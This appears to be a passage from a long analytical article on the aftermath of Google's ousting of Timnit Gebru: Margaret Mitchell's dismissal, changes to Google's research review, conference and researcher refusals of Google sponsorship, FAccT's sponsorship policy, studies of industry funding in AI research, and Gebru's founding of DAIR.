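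Gebru said in December 2020, "I don't think the end result was just about this paper." That seems right. The paper started the dispute, and her conditions and the email probably determined how quickly it ended. The earlier conflicts would help explain why a disagreement over references led both sides to issue ultimatums. The published documents don't show how much each of these factors mattered to the people who made the decision.

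### Mitchell's suspension and dismissal

Mitchell criticised Google publicly over Gebru's removal, and in January 2021 the company locked her out of its systems, saying she had downloaded and shared company documents. On 19 February she wrote on Twitter, "I'm fired." Google told Axios that a review had confirmed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees".

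The Vibes' *Google fires another lead AI ethics researcher* (2021) reports that the documents were supposedly meant to show discriminatory treatment of Gebru. A person familiar with the case told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending her old emails with Gebru about discrimination to a personal account and other addresses. This is compatible with Google's statement, and Mitchell may well have broken a security policy to preserve evidence against the company. Whether dismissal was proportionate depends on what else she copied, which Google has not specified.

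Mitchell's public response focused mostly on Google's conduct. She said Gebru's firing had caused a "domino effect of trauma", according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*. She later told Bloomberg that she had not wanted an adversarial relationship with Google and had hoped to stay for years.

Google dismissed Mitchell a day after putting Marian Croak, one of its few Black executives, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI, a reorganisation intended to give the team a fresh start. On the day of the dismissal, Dean told staff in a memo that Google should have handled Gebru's exit with "more sensitivity". Gebru replied on Twitter, "I write an email asking for things, I get fired".

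Samy Bengio, who had managed both women and whom they considered an ally, resigned on 6 April, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). In an internal poll, approval of Dean's performance on diversity and inclusion fell by 27 percentage points in a year, to 62%.

The published paper shows signs of the dispute. It lists Gebru under the affiliation Black in AI and Mitchell, who still worked at Google when the authors finished it, as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to the acknowledgements, an employer required some of the seven authors to remove their names. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, lecture slides from that September, Bender (2021) credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as the three missing authors.

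### Changes to research review

Google also promised to change how it reviews its scientists' papers. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), executives told a staff meeting on 19 February that new procedures would be in place before July, and teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess projects for risk. In his memo, Dean promised to clarify the rules for publishing "sensitive" research.

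Clearer rules would have helped Gebru, who could not find out what process Google was following, but they did not make the review more independent. In another February memo, Dean gave the legal department a permanent role in reviewing sensitive research, and some researchers told Bloomberg that lawyers had become an unhealthy presence in their work. The study of self-driving cars went ahead after Gebru left, but Waymo would see the results first and decide whether the researchers could publish them.

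### Simonite's June 2021 feature

Simonite's long feature, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, appeared in Wired on 8 June 2021. By then Platformer had published the main emails, MIT Technology Review had described the draft and interviewed Gebru, and Bloomberg had reported the team's earlier conflicts. *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, recommends the feature and quotes enough of it to show what was new.

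The most useful addition is an exchange between Gebru and Dean. In October 2020 Dean wrote in a glowing annual review that Gebru should help other teams make language software "consistent with our AI Principles". She replied that she was drafting a paper with Bender on the subject, and Dean answered that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Bloomberg had already reported Dean's advice, though it dated the review to the spring. It had not reported her reply or his answer. The exchange makes it hard to argue that the paper took Google's leaders by surprise, though Dean's interest was not formal approval. It also counts against the idea that Dean had wanted to keep her away from the topic.

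The feature also gave Google's reason for keeping the criticisms secret, which was that managers feared Gebru would spread them around the company. HOLO's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* highlights a comment from an employee with experience of research review, who said that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". That is one anonymous person's impression, but it supports the commercial explanation. Simonite reported that it was unclear who had decided to stop the paper, or why Gebru's predictable resistance led to her abrupt removal.

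Language Log's author found the published paper so "bland and uncontroversial" that Google's reaction made little sense, called the affair an own goal at best, and warned that the feature seems to rely mainly on Gebru's and Mitchell's side. A commenter named Seth argued that Simonite had shown too little sympathy for Google employees who feared public accusations of racism or sexism if they criticised the paper. Others replied that Google's managers held far more power than Gebru and had never made a convincing technical case. The commenters had no inside knowledge, but Seth identified a real gap, because the anonymous reviewers' own account of their objections is still missing.

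Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, could add to the record when it comes out, which Simon & Schuster lists as 16 February 2027. Verso Books, its other publisher, says the book culminates in her firing for co-writing the Stochastic Parrots paper, and Democracy Now! gave the same reason when it interviewed her in August 2026. That explanation is simpler than the one Gebru gave two weeks after she lost her job.

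## Researchers and conferences that refused Google's money

The first outsiders to act against Google over Gebru's removal were some AI researchers who said in December 2020 that they would not review the company's papers until it changed its stance on her, VentureBeat reported the following week. Conferences rely on volunteer reviewers to choose papers, and Google contributed more research to AI conferences than anyone else. A large boycott could therefore have caused it real trouble, but there is no sign that this one grew large enough. Google staff also held senior positions at these conferences. Hugo Larochelle, the general chair of that year's NeurIPS, the biggest AI research conference, led a Google Brain team in Montreal. He praised Gebru's past work but did not answer VentureBeat's question about corporate influence on academic research.

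### The refusals of March 2021

FAccT, the conference that was about to publish the Stochastic Parrots paper, had taken Google's sponsorship every year since the conference began in 2018. Around the start of March 2021, its executive committee decided to pause the sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, who co-chaired sponsorship, told VentureBeat that having Google as a sponsor would not be in the community's best interests and would "impede the Strategic Plan". He told Times Higher Education that Google would be "on equal footing" with any other organisation under the following year's policy. FAccT did not publish what each sponsor paid, so it is unknown how much money it gave up.

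The decision looked awkward from outside because Gebru had co-founded FAccT and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs, but Ekstrand said Gebru had no part in it. FAccT kept DeepMind, Google's sister company, as a sponsor.

That month two roboticists, Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell and Scott Niekum, withdrew from an invitation-only online research workshop run by Google. They gave up a professional opportunity, not funding. Soga TV's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a reprint of a CNN Business story, quotes Kress-Gazit calling the treatment of Gebru and Mitchell "a real fiasco" and reports her complaint that nobody had apologised to them. Wired also covered the withdrawals. ArnoldIT's *Eschewing the Google* (2021) quotes a complaint in the Wired story about Google's "astounding lack of leadership", but it does not name the reporter, so it does not establish that Simonite wrote the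 story.

Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario, gave up the most money. He had applied for a Google Research Scholar award in November 2020, partly because he thought Google was building a very good ethical AI team. Gebru's job there ended within weeks. On 10 March Google offered him $60,000 to study how companies deploy AI that tries to detect emotions. He declined that Friday "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell", their teammates and others in similar situations. He was open to working with Google again if its leaders addressed the harm they had caused.

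Stark pointed out that many people could not afford to refuse the money. His department had enough funding without the award. Vijay Chidambaram, who studies storage systems at the University of Texas at Austin, also said he could no longer accept Google's money. He had received $30,000 from the company in 2018 but had no current award to return.

### Three diversity groups end their sponsorship

On 10 May 2021 three groups that work to make AI research more diverse stopped accepting sponsorship from Google. In a joint statement, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and April Christina Curley, a recruiter who says Google fired her for calling out racism. They argued that Google had undermined inclusion and critical research, and had set a "dangerous precedent" for what research and advocacy it would permit. They said they would refuse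 sponsorship until Google addressed the harm. They also urged the company to allow research critical of its own products and invited its leaders to a meeting.

Google had given Queer in AI $20,000 and Widening NLP $15,000 the previous year, according to The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021), which attributes the figures to Wired. None of the three groups had turned down a corporate sponsor before. Lighthouse3's *AI Ethics Weekly* (2021) names Khari Johnson as the author of Wired's story on the groups, so the figures probably come from Johnson's reporting rather than Simonite's.

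That autumn a petition, *We call on AnitaB.org to reconsider sponsorships and partnerships!*, asked the organisation behind the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing, to follow them. It attracted 469 supporters. Gebru had made a similar appeal in her keynote at the conference on 29 September. According to the petition, Women in Machine Learning had also stopped accepting sponsorship from Google, though the announcement it cites was about an updated sponsorship policy.

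### What it cost Google

Stark's award and the two groups' sponsorships add up to $95,000, a trivial sum for Google. A company spokesperson told CNN Business that Google had made more than 6,500 academic and research grants over 15 years and that Stark was the first person to turn one down. The largest machine-learning conferences did not join the refusals. ICML remained open to Google's sponsorship for 2021, and NeurIPS said it would evaluate requests against guidelines that its sponsorship chairs had yet to apply.

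So any serious harm to Google had to come through its reputation and recruitment. Ali Alkhatib of the University of San Francisco told Bloomberg it was "shocking that Google would sabotage its efforts to become a credible center of research". Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* reports that staff had resigned and job candidates had turned down interviews, but gives no numbers. I expect this hurt Google's hiring most in AI ethics, where candidates were most likely to care about Gebru's case, and much less elsewhere.

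Google's leaders treated their reputation as a problem. At a staff meeting, an employee asked Jeff Dean about outsiders who said they would now read Google's papers "with more skepticism". Dean said the way to regain trust was to keep publishing cutting-edge work, including on responsible AI. This only partly answered the sceptics, who doubted whether Google would let its researchers publish unwelcome results.

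The day after the three groups' statement, Marian Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and increase their budget. She said failing to do things ethically "severely damages the brand". Google gave no timeline or details of the funding. Meredith Whittaker called the plan "a very desperate kind of cover-your-ass move" and expected Google to hire people who would not ask awkward questions. Dylan Baker, a software engineer working on ethical AI at Google, said adding staff under those conditions was "nothing but posturing". More researchers could still have done useful work, but hiring them would not provide the freedom to criticise Google's products that the groups had asked for.

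### The case against refusing

When a conference turns down a sponsor, much of the loss falls on people who had no say in the dispute. According to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), sponsors provided $365,000 of the $775,000 income in FAccT's 2022 budget, and registration fees provided $187,000. Without sponsors, the conference would have been roughly $150,000 to $200,000 short of its essential costs, depending on whether invited speakers count as essential. It would also have struggled to pay for $190,000 of travel and accessibility grants and $80,000 for diversity scholars and a community keynote. Students, campaigners and academics from poorer countries would have lost the most.

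Barocas and Hildebrandt also doubt that foundation money is a clean substitute for corporate sponsorship. Many foundations got their money from industry figures and invest their endowments in the same companies a conference might want to avoid. An academic conference that turns to foundations may also divert funding from civil society groups with fewer options. Barocas and Hildebrandt see corporate sponsorship as a sort of tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems the conference discusses.

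The people who refused Google's money did not discuss another difficulty with doing so. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company can influence a field without corrupting anyone, by funding researchers whose honest views already suit it. Those researchers then publish more and get promoted. If critics like Stark decline grants, the remaining recipients will on average be friendlier to the company, so refusal could make this effect slightly worse.

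However, taking the money also carries risks. Barocas and Hildebrandt list six, including distorted research agendas, unearned legitimacy for the sponsor, and dependence that makes it hard to refuse the sponsor's later demands. Some people may also stay away from an event if attending seems to endorse its funders. This last risk was especially serious for Black in AI, since Google had just dismissed one of the group's founders. For that reason, I think it was reasonable for the groups to refuse, even though refusing probably had little effect on Google and they needed the money far more than Google did.

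### How long the refusals lasted

FAccT's refusal of Google's money lasted at least another year. The conference's *Sponsorship Benefits* describes a temporary process for 2022 in which the steering committee voted on new sponsors, and on returning ones if at least two members objected. The committee rejected Google and Meta. But DeepMind, Google's sister company, gave $75,000, as much as any other sponsor, and companies provided 71% of the sponsorship money.

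Barocas and Hildebrandt also warned that members might vote to reject only the companies that had recently been in the news and accept others with similar records. A quarter of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences, including seven with ties to Microsoft. The review recommended that nobody vote on a sponsor that employs or funds them, or on its direct competitors. It also acknowledged that Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research, had a conflict of interest.

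Researchers disagreed about how far to limit corporate influence. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argued that the conference should do more than make individuals disclose their funding, and should give activists room to speak about harm from algorithms. Some community members quoted in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) wanted limits on corporate researchers' role in organising the event. Others hoped industry could still contribute, since it employed many good researchers.

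FAccT eventually adopted a permissive *Sponsorship Policy*. A proposed sponsor faces a vote only if at least two steering committee members object, and is rejected only if a majority votes against it. Sponsors cannot choose papers or speakers or earmark their money, and under the policy, accepting support "does not imply endorsement" of a sponsor's values or actions. By 2025 the funders included Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, according to ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025). That year's keynote speakers included a Google DeepMind employee and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had broken the news of the pause in 2021.

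The episode left behind some rules about sponsorship. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs a leading conference on language processing, adapted its conflict-of-interest policy for sponsors directly from FAccT's, but its *Sponsors* page for 2025 still listed Google in the Diamond tier. It is unclear whether Google ever met the leaders of the three diversity groups, or whether the groups later took its money again.

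### How much AI research depends on industry

Concern about this money predates Gebru's removal. Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined 17 position papers on the ethics or social impact of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that ten had at least one author with past or present financial ties to a big technology company. The sample is small and the ties include old consulting work, but the finding suggests that many prominent voices on AI ethics were not entirely independent.

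A much larger later study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), analysed about 49,800 papers from ten top AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022, so most academics could probably do without a company grant. These figures are lower bounds because they include only acknowledged funding.

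Companies play a larger role in research as employers than as grant funders, and refusing grants does not change their role as employers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that more than a third of language-processing papers in 2024 had at least one author who worked in industry.

Conferences would find it harder to do without corporate sponsorship. Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, counted 19,124 corporate sponsorships at 168 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, and fewer than a fifth of the companies accounted for 80% of them. Sponsorship in machine learning and computer vision grew enormously after 2015. Across computer science, sponsorship dipped in 2020–2024, which Wang tentatively attributes in part to the pandemic. A handful of refusals would be too few to show up in these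 numbers.

Disclosure is the mildest remedy for industry influence, but researchers in the neighbouring field of social media often omit it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, most of which went undisclosed. Research with industry ties also tended to focus less on the effects of the platforms' own features. This correlation could arise because companies fund people who already study other things.

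### Gebru's independent institute

By early 2022 Gebru had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent organisation whose research draws on the communities that technology affects. She told Fortune (2022) that she expected many large technology companies to blacklist her and did not want to work at the others. She made the institute "distributed" because people in some places have no influence over how AI develops. She also wanted its researchers to be free to conclude that a system should not exist. Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker left Google to join her. According to Engadget's *Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google*, the dismissals had deeply troubled both.

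Gebru still regards funding as the main problem. In *Timnit Gebru*, a June 2026 interview with Satyanarayana (2026), she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said its incentives must be "decoupled from corporations or the military". She said the money "needs to come from a different place" but did not say where. As an example of what small budgets can achieve, she cited Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that builds tools to revitalise languages and runs its own computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon.

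That model works well for building small systems and for research that needs little computing power. It works less well for studying the largest companies' products because, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, the companies control the data needed. Gebru's old team could at least ask for that data from inside Google, though the company decided what they could publish.
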